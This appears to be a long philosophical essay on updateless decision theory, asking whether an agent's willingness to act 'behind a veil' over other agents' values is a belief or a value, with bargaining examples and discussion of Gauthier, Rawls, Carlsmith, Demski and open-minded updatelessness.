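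The best argument that the difference is verbal relies on a mathematical fact about efficient (Pareto optimal) bargains. Suppose the agents can split their resources or toss coins, so that they can achieve any mixture of two achievable outcomes. If we plot the amount of A's good along one axis and B's along the other, the possible outcomes fill a convex shape, meaning one with no dents. Every efficient outcome lies on the outer edge, and through any point on that edge we can draw a straight line that leaves the whole shape on one side. The slope of the line gives an exchange rate between the two goods. If we turn that rate into value weights, no possible outcome has a higher weighted sum than the outcome at that point.

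So any efficient bargain maximises some weighted sum of the two utility functions, and we could describe the bargainers as veil agents who happened to use those weights. Treutlein recommends something close to this, which is to choose the bargain first and work out the weights afterwards. Chi and Aldred suggest benefiting other cooperators' values whenever you can do so more efficiently than you can benefit your own, which also sounds like advice a veil agent would follow.

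The redescription works well for the original gift case. The weighted sum is highest when both agents give, for any weight on A's values between 1/4 and 3/4. A pair of bargainers could therefore be described as veil agents with equal weights, or with a weight of 0.3 or 0.7 on A's values.

It works less well when A has 10 units of resources and B has 1. In the Nash bargaining solution, A gives a sixth of its resources and B gives everything. B gives everything in every row of the table.

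| How the agents choose | Share A gives | A's good | B's good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum, 0.74 on A's values | All | 3 | 30 |
| Weighted sum, 0.75 on A's values | Any share | 3 to 13 | 0 to 30 |
| Weighted sum, 0.76 on A's values | None | 13 | 0 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 1/6 | 11.3 | 5 |

Only a weight of exactly 3/4 is compatible with the bargain. If A gives a share a, the sum with that weight is

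3/4 × (13 − 10a) + 1/4 × 30a = 9.75

for every value of a. The veil agent is indifferent between giving nothing, giving a sixth and giving everything, so the sum permits the bargain but cannot select it.

One could add a rule for breaking ties, but that rule alone would have to determine the bargain. Suppose that without a deal, A would waste one of its 10 units through neglect, and with a deal it would waste none. The agents can still achieve the same outcomes, and the weight that fits is still 3/4. But A's disagreement point is now 9 instead of 10, so A has more to gain from a deal. The Nash solution maximises (4 − 10a) × (30a − 1), which makes a about 0.22. An agent that bargains therefore gives more than before, while an agent that only ranks outcomes by their weighted sum has no reason to change.

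### Weights that depend on bargaining power

The redescription is hard to apply to the gift case because the exchange rates are constant, so the set of possible outcomes has straight edges. In Treutlein's example of Alice and Bob, Bob's utility has diminishing returns, so the edge is curved and a single weight can pick out a single bargain. With 10 units for Alice and 5 for Bob, the Nash solution also maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with a weight of about 0.34 on Alice's.

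The trouble is that this weight changes when Bob's resources change, even if nobody's values do.

| Bob's resources | Weight on Alice's utility that fits the bargain |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 1 |

A veil agent could write a different weight into its policy for each level of resources. But then it would not be maximising any one weighted sum, and it would miss opportunities that a real veil agent would take. Suppose Bob is equally likely to have 5 units or 10. At the bargain they reach when Bob has 5, a small extra sacrifice by Alice brings Bob about 0.52 units of utility for each unit she loses. When Bob has 10, it brings him only about 0.37. So before anyone knows what Bob has, they could agree that Alice will sacrifice slightly more if he has 5 and slightly less if he has 10. Bob would expect to gain from this without Alice expecting to lose anything.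 Agents who strike a separate bargain in each situation miss this gain, which an agent with one fixed weight gets automatically.

If Alice and Bob bargained before learning what Bob has, one weight would cover both situations and the redescription would work again. But the weight would still depend on how well each expected to do without a deal.

It is doubtful whether such a weight counts as a prior over values. A similar doubt applies to the fair prior that fits the bargaining machine in *Geometric UDT*. Its probability that people value rainbows fell from 47% to 9% just because rainbows were worth more, which is no reason to change an ordinary belief about what people want. The number is used to rank policies, which is one thing we want from a prior, but it does not measure what the machine expects to be true. Chalmers would advise against arguing about whether it is really a prior, because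 once we have said which of these roles it plays, the only question left is how to use the word.

If we may choose new weights for every case, we can describe any efficient behaviour as being updateless about values, so the description is uninformative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports a similar worry about expected utility theory, that a suitable description of the options can make any apparently irrational preference look rational. Some behaviour still can't be described as updateless about values. For example, when d is 0.2, two fixed-values agents both keep, which gives each good a total of 1 when both goods could have had 3. No weights shared by both agents make that the best outcome.

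### Is a weight a belief or a value?

Comparing choices also cannot always separate probabilities from utilities, because UDT multiplies the probability of each history by its utility, and different combinations of the two can lead to the same choices. *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* illustrates this with a coin that has a 90% chance of landing heads. On the view it defends, this probability means that you care nine times as much about the futures in which the coin lands heads as about those in which it lands tails. If you can choose either $1 if the coin lands heads or $5 if it lands tails, you should choose the $1 whether 90% describes your beliefs or your concern, since 0.9 × 1 is more than 0.1 × 5.

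Wei Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) compares four interpretations of the weights we give to possible worlds:

- Only one world is real, and the weights are our beliefs about which one it is.
- All the worlds are real, and the weights are our beliefs about which one we are in.
- Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is.
- All the worlds are real, and the weights measure how much we care about each one.

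In each case, Wei Dai found the choice of weights arbitrary. The weights are supposed to represent complete ignorance, but any particular set contains information that must have come from somewhere. He leaned towards the caring interpretation because people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

One reader asked why, on that view, we shouldn't just care about the worlds in which everything goes our way. The reply was that we do care about other worlds too. If someone proved to you that all possible worlds were real, would you put all your money into lottery tickets? If not, you may already care more about simple, orderly worlds. The reader agreed that this was a good point but still wondered what they would actually experience, because wishful thinking had failed when they had tried it.

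Philosophers of physics have reached a similar position by considering the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a measurement happens in some branch of the universe. In *Understanding Deutsch’s Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, Greaves argues that an agent who accepts this interpretation is not uncertain about what will happen. The agent should care about all her future branches, and the "probabilities" in her decisions can represent how much she cares about each.

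On the caring interpretation, the difference between A's prior and A's value weights starts to disappear. If A puts a weight of 1/2 each on gardens and music behind the veil, it makes the same choices as an agent with the same prior that has always wanted both goods equally. We could describe A as updateless about its values, or as having broad values that it never set aside.

But A wants only gardens, and it knows this. So the value weights don't accurately describe either what A wants now or what it believes it wants. They make more sense as part of a standard that A uses to judge its own acts.

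In 2010 McAllister, who wrote the compact formula for UDT, suggested that we could think of any UDT agent as caring only about the actual world, and only about whether its act there maximises a certain fixed function. People usually imagine instead that the agent cares about all possible worlds in proportion to how probable they seemed when someone built it. McAllister called his version "the ultimate deontologist", because it wants to do the right thing and does not care what happens as a result. It is satisfied after paying Omega $100, even though it does not care about the other possible world where it got $10,000.

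Omega could not really mug this agent, because doing the right thing gives it everything it wants. McAllister did not change the formula for UDT, and offered the deontologist as a way of understanding the agent rather than a claim about its inner workings. He later limited the idea to cases where the agent's utility splits neatly into a probability and a utility for each world. If A is described this way, it may make music for a music lover who never existed without caring about either the music or the music lover.

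In the most general form of UDT, there may be no probabilities to interpret. Wei Dai described a choice between a free apple, a free orange and a box that costs a penny and contains one or the other, depending on a coin toss. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser that cares only about the fruit and the penny never buys the box, since one of the free fruits is at least as good. A UDT agent can score combinations of worlds, and it may prefer an apple in one and an orange in the other to the same fruit in both. It can then buy the box without having any belief about which world is real. (A reader pointed out that it could save the penny by tossing it.)

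### Different beliefs that fit the same preferences

Even in ordinary decision theory, an agent's preferences may not determine its beliefs. In Richard Jeffrey's theory, an agent has preferences about whether propositions are true, including propositions about its own acts. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each way is given that the proposition is true. Ethan Bolker proved that preferences meeting certain conditions always fit this formula. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the same preferences can fit it with two probability functions that disagree about which of two propositions is more likely.

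Demski, who credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant, shows why with a picture. Each event is an arrow whose horizontal length is its probability and whose vertical length is its probability times its utility, so the arrow's slope is the event's utility. We combine two events that can't both happen by adding their arrows. Rotating or stretching the whole picture changes the probabilities and utilities. But as long as all the probabilities stay positive, it doesn't change which arrows are steeper than which, so the preferences stay the same.

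In the gift case, even d changes. Suppose A thinks all four outcomes are equally likely, so d is 0. Its utility is the amount of its own good minus 2, which ranks outcomes and gambles the same way as the amount itself. Adding 0.4 times the product of probability and utility to each original probability gives the second set of probabilities in the table. With the new utilities, each new probability times its utility equals the original product.

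| Outcome | Probability | Utility | New probability | New utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both give | 0.25 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| A gives, B keeps | 0.25 | −2 | 0.05 | −10 |
| A keeps, B gives | 0.25 | 2 | 0.45 | 1.11 |
| Both keep | 0.25 | −1 | 0.15 | −1.67 |

With the original numbers, giving is worth −0.5 to A and keeping is worth 0.5. With the new ones, giving is worth about −0.63 and keeping about 0.42. A prefers to keep in both cases, and its ranking of every other combination of these outcomes is also unchanged. But under the new numbers, B is 87.5% likely to give if A gives and 75% likely if A keeps, so d is 0.125. B is also 80% likely to give overall, instead of 50%. A's preferences among these outcomes therefore do not determine the correlation strength, even though it looked like a belief about another agent.

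This result supports the verbal view less than it might seem to. Both sets of numbers describe an A that wants only its own good and prefers to keep. Changing the numbers in this way always preserves A's preferences, so it can't turn A into an agent that prefers to give. The result shows only that we can't always separate beliefs from values by looking at preferences.

The result also depends on which preferences we consider. Leonard Savage's older theory yields a single probability function, but only by assuming that the agent has preferences about some strange acts, such as one whose outcome in cold weather is drinking lemonade in hot weather. James Joyce suggests adding conditions on the agent's judgments about which propositions are more likely than others. Richard Bradley gets a unique answer by including preferences about "if" statements. Joyce doesn't think the lack of uniqueness is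 a defect, since he sees no reason to expect reasonable conditions on preferences alone to reveal exactly what someone believes.

The line is especially unclear for questions about one's own place in the world. Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* discusses the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Researchers wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and they erase her memory of each waking. Each time she wakes, she chooses between getting a chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one if a random number between 0 and 1 is below p. We could define her probability of heads as the p that makes her indifferent. If eating and forgetting two chocolates is twice as good as one, p is 1/3. If two are no better than one, p is about 0.382. So her "probability" depends partly on how she values a repeated experience.

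Wei Dai returned to this problem in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023). UDT turns different approaches to such puzzles into different preferences, which seems to sidestep the question of which approach is correct. Dai wondered whether this is right and, if so, "where are these preferences supposed to come from?" We can ask the same about value weights. Someone who calls them preferences rather than beliefs still has to explain why A should use 1/2 instead of 1/10.

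### Looking beyond choices

If choices can't settle what an agent believes and values, we need other evidence. Suppose A used to give and has now stopped. It may have lowered its estimate of d, or it may have come to care less about B's good. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* makes the general point that behaviour alone does not distinguish a change in values from a change in beliefs. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that theorems like Bolker's and Savage's can't establish what degrees of belief and utilities are.

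Many economists think preferences are just patterns of choice, so two agents that would always choose alike have the same preferences. Most philosophers think a preference is a judgment that explains a choice, so on their view it makes sense to look for differences between agents that choose alike.

We can start by comparing the agents' reasons. In the original gift case, a fixed-values A gives for the sake of a return, while a veil agent gives because B's good counts too. This difference is clear if we can find out what the reasons are, but agents can be wrong about why they act, and they can have several reasons at once. For example, someone brought up to be kind may later learn about ECL and use it to explain habits they already had.

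Regret about an outcome does not show which procedure A used. Suppose A gives and then learns that B kept, so there are 0 units of A's good and 4 of B's. A fixed-values agent will wish that things had gone differently, but it may still think that giving was a reasonable bet. A veil agent will rank this result above both keeping, because it weights the two goods equally in its total, but it still wants gardens and has none. It may regret the lack of gardens while approving of its choice. It would be more informative if A wished it had followed a different policy, even given what it knew at the time.

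We could also look at what A would build as its successor. A fixed-values agent would normally want a successor that shares its love of gardens and helps B only when doing so leads to more gardens. A veil agent might build one that pursues the weighted sum directly, but a bargainer could do so too. If A's choice of successor is evidence about B's choice, A may get more gardens by building an agent that sincerely wants both gardens and music, because B is then more likely to do the same. An A that only cares₂ about music could therefore build a successor that cares₁ about it, so we could infer little about A's own values from its successor's. The successor would go on making music even if it discovered that B had never done its part.

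A's response to news about d is more informative. Suppose A puts d at 0.5 and gives, then learns that B reasons quite differently, so d is only 0.2. If A has fixed values, its expected gain from giving falls from 0.5 to −0.4, and it stops giving. A veil agent with equal weights and no aversion to risk keeps giving.

A defender of the verbal view could say that A's weight on B's values has fallen. But evidence about how B makes decisions is not usually evidence about how much music matters. The defender might answer that A cares more about agents who resemble it, as many people care more about their relatives. To separate resemblance from influence, we could let A see what B chose before choosing. B still resembles A just as much, but A can no longer treat its own choice as evidence about B's, so d is 0. If A now keeps, it was probably interested in the return.

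If A gives even after seeing B's choice, the result is ambiguous, since an agent that is updateless about facts might do so for the sake of its own good. A better test uses a case where B could never have had anything to give, according to any prior that A would use. If A still gives, it must either care about B's good or follow a standard that gives weight to B's good. This test can distinguish the two procedures, but it can't show whether A is behind a veil, has broad values or is McAllister's deontologist.

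### Counting one intuition twice

The distinction also affects how generous an agent should be. Wei Dai, worried about double counting, asked Christiano whether the golden rule is about values, which are an input to a decision theory, or about policy, which is an output. Someone who builds the rule into their values and then also applies UDT could end up too nice, or too sure that they should be nice.

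To see how large the effect could be, suppose A feels that it should give up 1 unit of its own good if this makes more than 4 units of B's, but not if it makes fewer. Let m be the number of units that each agent can make for the other by giving up 1, and let v be how much A values a unit of B's good compared with a unit of its own. By giving, A changes its expected utility by

−1 + m × v + d × (m − v)

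The last term is the value A expects from B's response. If B gives, A gets m units of its own good, but B makes 1 fewer unit of B's good, which A values at v.

A could explain its intuition by supposing that v is 1/4 and d is 0, or that v is 0 and d is 1/4. On either explanation, it gives when m is above 4. If it accepts both explanations in full, setting v and d each to 1/4, it gives when m is above 2.125, which makes it almost twice as willing to help without any new evidence. If v and d contribute equally to the intuition, each should be only about 0.127, which keeps the threshold at 4.

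Christiano replied that the golden rule was an intuition he had before making any detailed judgments about decision theory or values, and before separating the two, which seemed "super murky" to him. If he learned that decision theory captured the intuition, the intuition would give him less evidence about his values, and vice versa. He added that he might endorse some forms of double counting.

This reply seems sensible, although A can't treat v and d alike. Since d depends on how B makes decisions, A can't adjust it to fit a feeling about fairness. If A has independent evidence that d is 1/4, that is enough to explain the intuition, and A should go back to whatever value of v its other evidence supports. The screening off is only partial because an intuition can have more than one source.

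A can also be right to count both considerations, because valuing B's good is different from having influence over B. Suppose A finds that it would make the same sacrifice for agents who could never repay it. That would support a v of 1/4 independently of d. If the evidence about B also supports a d of 1/4, A should give whenever m is above 2.125, and its original intuition was not generous enough.

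## Whether to set one's values aside, and how far

A can learn from evidence about how B reasons whether giving is likely to bring a return, but not whether to judge its choice from a standpoint where B's good counts even if A gets nothing in return. A has to decide whether to take up such a standpoint and, if so, how much of what it knows about itself to ignore.

### Reasons to go behind the veil

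Christiano's reason was the golden rule, which he had discussed in *The golden rule* (2014). In 2018 he wrote that the rule appealed to him for more than its usefulness in repeated dealings. He would hesitate to let the people of Earth mistreat the people of Alpha Centauri, for much the same reasons he would object to one country mistreating another. He thought our relationship with an unaligned AI might be similar, since we have all the power only because we got here first.

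On its own, the golden rule doesn't limit how much A should give. If A imagines being B, it will want A to give, even if A has to give up a whole unit to produce a tenth of a unit of B's good. Someone who always did what the other side would want could give away everything and achieve almost nothing. To avoid this, A has to imagine both losing the unit and receiving the gift, and ask which rule it would prefer if it didn't know which side it was on, which is already a choice behind the veil of ignorance. With equal weights and equal units, A gives only if giving up one unit produces more than one unit of B's good.

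Another reason is that A's values are partly an accident. If A's history had gone differently, it might have loved music and found gardens dull, so filling a world with gardens can seem arbitrary. One reader of Christiano's 2018 post suggested replacing the question "do I want that?" with "could I imagine wanting that by only changing non-essential facts?" The answer depends on which facts are essential, which the reader did not claim to know. Wanting music passes this test if A's love of gardens is inessential, but if nothing about A is essential, every possible goal passes, including a wish to cause as much pain as possible.

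The fact that A came to love gardens by chance doesn't imply that gardens matter less to A, or that music matters more. A's dislike of arbitrariness also came from its history, and with a different history A might not have it. So the argument should persuade A if A already objects to arbitrary favouritism, but in that case A cares about more than gardens.

### The king who need not sign

Scott Alexander points out in *Cooperation Un-Veiled* (Slate Star Codex) that in reality there is no veil of ignorance, only a king who knows he is the king and would like to go on oppressing people.

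Alexander imagines a hundred men, Mr. 1 to Mr. 100, who meet in random pairs. The man with the higher number always wins a fight and can oppress the other. A god enforces any agreement they make. Suppose oppression hurts the victim exactly as much as it helps the oppressor. In a hundred meetings, Mr. 25 gains 25 times and loses 75 times, so he wants a ban. Mr. 99 gains 99 times and loses once, so he does not. He would support a ban only on oppression that hurts the victim about a hundred times as much as it helps the oppressor, and Mr. 100 has no reason to agree to anything.

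A man who didn't know his number would ban any oppression that cost the victim more than the oppressor gained, because he would be equally likely to be the victim or the oppressor. But men who know their numbers can't maintain even the weakest agreement. Mr. 99 needs protection only from Mr. 100, who won't sign, so Mr. 99 has nothing to gain by signing. Mr. 98 then has nothing to gain either, and so on down to Mr. 2. Alexander called this a stupid result and thought there ought to be some superrational way to avoid it, but he wasn't sure what it would be.

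Correlation alone doesn't help, because each man benefits only when men stronger than him are restrained. Nobody could oppress Mr. 100, so a ban brings him nothing, however closely the weaker men's choices match his. Once he drops out, a ban brings Mr. 99 nothing either, because only Mr. 100 could oppress him.

Alexander also suggests making the fights uncertain, so that each man's chance of winning is his strength divided by the two men's combined strength. Mr. 100 would then win only about 69% of his fights, so he would gain from a ban on any oppression that harmed the victim more than about two and a quarter times as much as it benefited the oppressor. The powerful can therefore have a reason to accept rules without pretending not to know who they are, but only if they are really uncertain about something, and A already knows whether it loves gardens.

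### Gauthier's bargainers and Rawls's parties

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from the self-interest of people who know exactly who they are. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts this approach with Rawls's. Rawls's parties don't know their place in society, so each has a reason to worry about everyone's fate, whereas Gauthier's bargainers know their strengths and may care nothing for one another. They agree on terms and keep them even when they could gain by cheating, because other people can recognise cheats and will refuse to deal with them.

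Gauthier does add one restriction, which he calls the Lockean proviso. Roughly, people who want to cooperate may not make each other worse off than they would have been without any interaction, except where necessary to avoid becoming worse off themselves. The proviso is meant to rule out beating a neighbour and then offering to stop in exchange for good terms. Carlsmith doesn't see why purely self-interested agents would all accept it.

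When A has 10 units of resources and B has 1, Gauthier's bargainers would act much like fixed-values agents. Carlsmith describes them as using the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In its standard form, each side's largest possible gain is the most it could get while leaving the other no worse off than without a deal. A then gives 1/6 of its resources, as in the Nash solution, and ends up with about 11.3 units of its own good instead of 10. The share rises to about 24% only if the largest gains include outcomes that the other side would refuse. If we apply Rawls's maximin rule to the units, A gives 32.5% and each side gets 9.75, slightly less than the 10 A would have had without a deal. If A has one unit and B has nothing to offer, Gauthier's A keeps everything, while maximin requires A to give a quarter of its unit, leaving 0.75 for each side.

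These differences become much worse in Carlsmith's example of Big and Little. Each man can make one happy day for himself or two for the other. Big can also make three happy days for himself by burning Little alive. Big would get only two from cooperating, so on Gauthier's view an egoistic Big burns Little. The proviso doesn't protect Little, because it applies only between people who intend to cooperate. If Little could offer only 1.1 happy days, Big would burn him to get 1.2.

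Someone who might turn out to be either man would choose differently. Even if burning merely left Little with no happy days, an even chance of three happy days or none would average 1.5, which is less than the certain two if both men cooperate. Protecting people who have no bargaining power is probably the best argument for the veil. But Big knows which man he is, so the veil protects Little only if Big is willing to set that knowledge aside.

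Carlsmith also doubts that Gauthier gives people the right reasons for behaving well. Suppose an egoist beats up a homeless man for fun and gets away with it. On Gauthier's view, the egoist's mistake was to break terms that would have served his own interests, which leaves out the harm to the man he beat. The veil has a milder version of the same problem, since "I might have been him" is also a roundabout reason not to hurt someone. Carlsmith once thought this objection to Gauthier was close to decisive, but he now gives it less weight. If reasons depend on what an agent cares about, it is hard to give an agent that cares about nobody else any other kind of reason.

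### Do the arguments for being updateless about facts carry over?

An agent with fixed values has a clear motive to commit itself before it sees the evidence. Before Omega tosses the coin, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 in expectation by the agent's own values, which the toss doesn't change.

Soto's description of updating makes it sound like a change of values. Before a coin toss, the agent cares about what happens on both heads and tails. Once it sees the result, it cares only about what happens on the side that came up, and its earlier and later selves can work against each other, as they would if its utility function had changed. If an agent can avoid this conflict by sticking to its earlier prior, perhaps it should also stick to some earlier standpoint on values.

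But following that advice can lead an agent away from the veil. Suppose A loves gardens today, has an even chance of waking up tomorrow as a music lover, and has one unit of resources to use. It can expect half a unit of gardens if it makes no commitment, and a whole unit if it binds itself to make gardens whatever it comes to want. A therefore has a reason to protect its current values from those it might acquire. It would let the music lover have music only if that led to more gardens, or if A already wanted its later self to get whatever it then valued.

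It may not be enough that A would have agreed to the veil if asked in time. Carlsmith knows someone who describes his ethic as keeping the contracts he would have signed, but people would sign almost anything in the right circumstances. In Carlsmith's example, Eccentric Ed offers you ten million dollars to press a button that will dispose you, for the next four hours, to tear out a handful of your hair whenever someone shouts "Eureka!" It is worth pressing the button. But if Ed never made the offer, the fact that you would have accepted gives you no reason to tear out your hair.

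So A needs a reason to keep this particular hypothetical agreement. Gauthier answered a similar objection by arguing that keeping to the terms people would have chosen makes society as much like a voluntary association as possible. Carlsmith likes the idea but points out that an egoist need not care about it. Likewise, A need not care what it would have agreed to behind the veil. A may want to treat B in a way both would have accepted before either knew which of the two it would be, but then that wish is one of A's values, and A is acting on it when it gives. If A has no such wish, the case for being updateless about facts does not give it one.

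### How far back to go

If A does have this wish, it still has to choose a standpoint to judge from, and moving that standpoint by a single event can change what A does. Imagine that half of all agents like A grow up in a town of gardeners, where 95% come to love gardens and the rest love music. The other half grow up in a town of musicians, where the proportions are reversed. A grew up among gardeners, and it weights values by their probability. If it judges from just after its birthplace was settled, gardens get 0.95 and A keeps its unit. If it judges from just before, gardens get 0.5 and A gives it away.

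Carlsmith raises this problem for updateless decision theories in general. Textbook cases specify a prior, but real people already know a lot when they start to reason this way, and they have no obvious earlier point to return to. There may never have been a time when you knew about Omega's offer but not how the coin landed, so you may have to decide from a standpoint that nobody has ever occupied.

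The least extreme choice is the standpoint of an earlier version of yourself, who had actual beliefs and values you can consult. But your earlier self may have been ignorant or may have belonged to a religion you have since rejected. You could imagine a wiser version of that self, but then you have to decide which facts it should know.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, knowing that becoming a parent can change what someone values. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he suggests that people facing such decisions should think of themselves as a group of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding for the group. Future selves should get some weight because they will live with the result, and past selves may deserve some because they made sacrifices. The present self may get a little extra.

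For example, suppose you now score a life without children at 6 and life as a parent at 4, but you would score life as a parent at 9 if you adopted a child. Suppose too that these scores are comparable, and that your values would stay the same if you didn't adopt. If your present self gets a weight of w and your future self gets the rest, adopting is worth 4w + 9 × (1 − w) and not adopting is worth 6, so adopting is better if w is below 0.6. Pettigrew accepts that his reasons leave a lot of room for choosing the weights, so two people with these scores could reasonably decide differently.

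These reasons wouldn't get A as far as B. They apply to selves who are affected by the decision or helped make it possible, and all of those selves belong to one person. A self that might have loved music but never existed made no sacrifices and won't live with the result. If A has loved gardens all its life and expects to go on doing so, all the selves these reasons apply to love gardens too.

To include music, A could choose from the standpoint of the moment before its values formed, which covers all the values its upbringing might have produced, weighted by how likely each was. But as with the other attempts to choose without any values, there is no one to make the choice. It is also unclear what counts as part of A's upbringing. Carlsmith imagines a soul about to enter the world, and asks what features it has and in what order it acquired them.

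At the extreme, A could adopt a prior over all possible values. This avoids favouring the gardeners' town over the musicians', but it also includes the values of people who want to relieve suffering and of beings who want to increase it. If every set of values has an equally weighted opposite on the same scale, they all cancel out and A has no reason to do anything.

Weights based on simplicity would break these ties, but possibly in strange ways. A common method halves the weight of a hypothesis for each extra bit needed to describe it. If "make as many pebbles as possible" is 20 bits shorter than a full description of A's love of gardens, it gets about a million times as much weight. If A lists values just because something could have them, the list would also include goals that make no difference to anyone's experience. Carlsmith mentions an unconscious system that strongly "prefers" to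 keep gummy bears out of a certain patch of desert. A would have to list this preference along with a wish to be free from pain.

This goes too far for an agent whose reason is the golden rule. The rule is about how to treat others who can gain or lose from what one does. It supports listing B's values, even if B has nothing to give, but it doesn't obviously support listing the values of beings that will never exist.

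### Choosing a prior

As Demski's Lizard World showed, a broad prior also causes trouble for an agent that is updateless only about facts. Wei Dai asked why rewards from imaginary lizards were a special problem for updateless agents, since an ordinary agent might also give up apples for life because it expects a god to reward it after death. Demski agreed that both have a problem but thought the updateless agent's was worse, because an ordinary agent has ways of dealing with such hypotheses that don't help an agent that still cares about worlds it knows it isn't in.

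In another of Demski's examples, Omega comes back every week and always uses the result of the same coin toss. The coin landed tails, so you pay $100 each time. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 each time. If money always has the same value to you, paying is as good a policy in the hundredth week as in the first. Demski suspected that by then many people would feel foolish for paying so much to benefit a world that never existed. Some readers did not feel this way, and one saw little difference between this example and a single mugging with a recurring payment. Demski later accepted that the example mainly persuades people who already have the intuition.

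Demski considers a rule, but doesn't claim it is correct, under which the agent always judges from a prior that lags behind its observations but eventually takes account of each one. The agent would pay Omega for a while and then stop. Applied to values, this rule would make the veil temporary, because A's standpoint would eventually include the fact that A loves gardens.

Bargaining between the possible worlds is another way to limit the payments. Suppose you start with $500 and Omega will come five times. Demski's rule is to maximise your final money on tails multiplied by your final money on heads. If you pay k times, the product is

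(500 − 100k) × (500 + 10,000k)

Paying twice gives 300 × 20,500 = 6.15 million, slightly more than the 6.1 million from paying three times. Paying every time gives zero. So the tails world makes some sacrifice but does not give up everything. (This assumes that with no agreement each world would get nothing, which makes the tails world's position look worse than it is.)

A prior broader than one's own would sacrifice things for worlds one doesn't believe in, and a narrower one would miss trades one would endorse. Demski points out that people don't know exactly what their own prior is, which makes it hard to avoid these problems by using exactly that prior. Suppose we had narrowed it down to two candidates, one of which would lead to a catastrophe by the standards of the other. We would want a machine acting for us to find out which was really ours and then use only that one.

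### When more updatelessness makes things worse

In 2024, Soto argued against the idea that very intelligent agents will avoid conflict just by being updateless. The trade-off between using information and keeping the benefits of ignoring it arises even in mathematics. If you learn the trillionth digit of pi, you may do better at mathematics, but you may no longer be willing to pay an Omega that bets on that digit. If you commit to not using what you learn, you keep the benefits of the bet but lose the benefits of the knowledge.

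Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop functional decision theory, replied that an updateless agent never needs to avoid learning anything, because it responds to new information in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto had anticipated something like this in the post. If the agent uses what it has learned to decide which information to act on, other agents can take advantage of its response, but if it doesn't, its actions depend on what its past self happened to understand.

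The danger is greatest when agents compete to commit themselves first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who watches the other and swerves when necessary will never crash, but a rival who knows this can drive straight on. So each driver has a reason to commit to driving straight before learning much about the other, or even thinking carefully about them, and if both do this, they crash.

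Two agents could get into similar trouble over values. A could commit early to a standpoint that gives gardens nearly all the weight, expecting B to settle for whatever A offers. If B does the same with music, they may reach no deal, although both would have preferred almost any division of the gains. If A instead commits early to being generous, it may give away its unit on terms it would have rejected after a little more thought.

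### Revising the prior when something new turns up

An agent can also make a bad commitment because some possibility never occurred to it. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, illustrates this with a version of Chicken in which a perfect predictor moves first, foreseeing what Alice will do. Alice gets 0 if it swerves and she drives on, −1 if it drives on and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. She plans to drive on whatever happens, because an ordinary predictor will foresee this and swerve.

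Then the predictor drives on, and Alice considers for the first time that some predictors might be "crazy" and drive on whatever she does. A closed-minded Alice would stick to her plan, but an open-minded one asks what prior she should have started with if she had thought of crazy predictors then. If she gives the crazy kind a probability of p, always driving on is worth −10p, while swerving when the predictor drives on is worth −1, so she should swerve if p is above 1/10. If she considers the two kinds equally likely, her original plan is worth −5, so she changes it.

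Alice changes her starting point because it left out crazy predictors, and then chooses the policy that looks best from there. This isn't ordinary updating, because she doesn't treat the predictor's move as evidence that it is crazy. If she had thought of crazy predictors from the beginning and considered them very rare, she would still drive on.

An ordinary predictor can exploit Alice's open-mindedness. If it knows that driving on will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve, it can drive on, leaving her with −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues also describe an Alice who refuses to revise her plan when doing so would make her exploitable. They prefer the Alice who sometimes gets exploited, because the other may have to follow a plan she now considers a mistake.

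The remedy requires a way to set the new prior. One popular proposal, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities, but it doesn't determine how much probability the new one should get. Critics object that a new possibility can change those ratios. Schipper (2025) describes an agent that has several priors and more confidence in some than in others. When it becomes aware of something new, it may switch from the prior it was using to another. Schipper suggests that this may suit experiences that transform a person.

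### Newly discovered values

Macé and colleagues leave open whether agents should be open-minded about their values. The answer seems to depend on what the agent has discovered.

Suppose A has fixed values and discovers that the universe contains agents who love dancing, which it had never considered possible. A has learned a fact about the world, that it has more potential partners than it knew of. It can ask what policy it should have adopted if it had known about them, and judge each policy by how many gardens it could expect as a result. This remedy works much as it did for Alice.

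If A is behind the veil, it has to decide how much weight dancing gets, and weighting gardens and music equally doesn't determine this. Suppose one unit of resources can make 10 dances, each counting as much as a unit of gardens or music. If dancing has weight w and gardens and music split the rest equally, spending the unit on dancing adds 10w to the total, and giving it to B adds 3 × (1 − w)/2. A switches to dancing once w is above about 0.13. Weighting all three equally would give dancing 1/3, so just learning about dancing would redirect all of A's resources.

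Alice can discover that she has overestimated the number of crazy predictors by observing more of them, and her policy can respond, but no similar observation would show A that it had given dancing too much weight. An open-minded veil agent is also easy to exploit. If its list includes all possible values, someone who wants dances can get them by describing a love of dancing to it, even if nobody else shares that love. A can reduce this risk by listing only values that existing agents hold, since it can at least look for evidence of those.

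The case is different again if A discovers something about itself. Perhaps it hears music for the first time and realises that it would always have loved it. If A was unsure what it valued, this is useful evidence that it shouldn't ignore, just as Demski's machine shouldn't ignore evidence about which prior is ours. But the experience might instead have changed A into an agent that its earlier self would not have wanted to become. Macé and colleagues mention that one reason an open-minded agent might choose to become closed-minded is that it may expect to acquire preferences it doesn't endorse now.

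An agent that can't tell which has happened has a reason to avoid irreversible changes. Christiano made a similar point about successors. He would strongly prefer an aligned AI even if we knew how to build an unaligned one that would probably be a good successor, because with an aligned AI we could keep thinking before we did anything irreversible. Similarly, A can give its unit to B without permanently changing itself to weight gardens and music equally. A would lose any deals that depended on a permanent commitment, but it could still change its mind about how much music should count.
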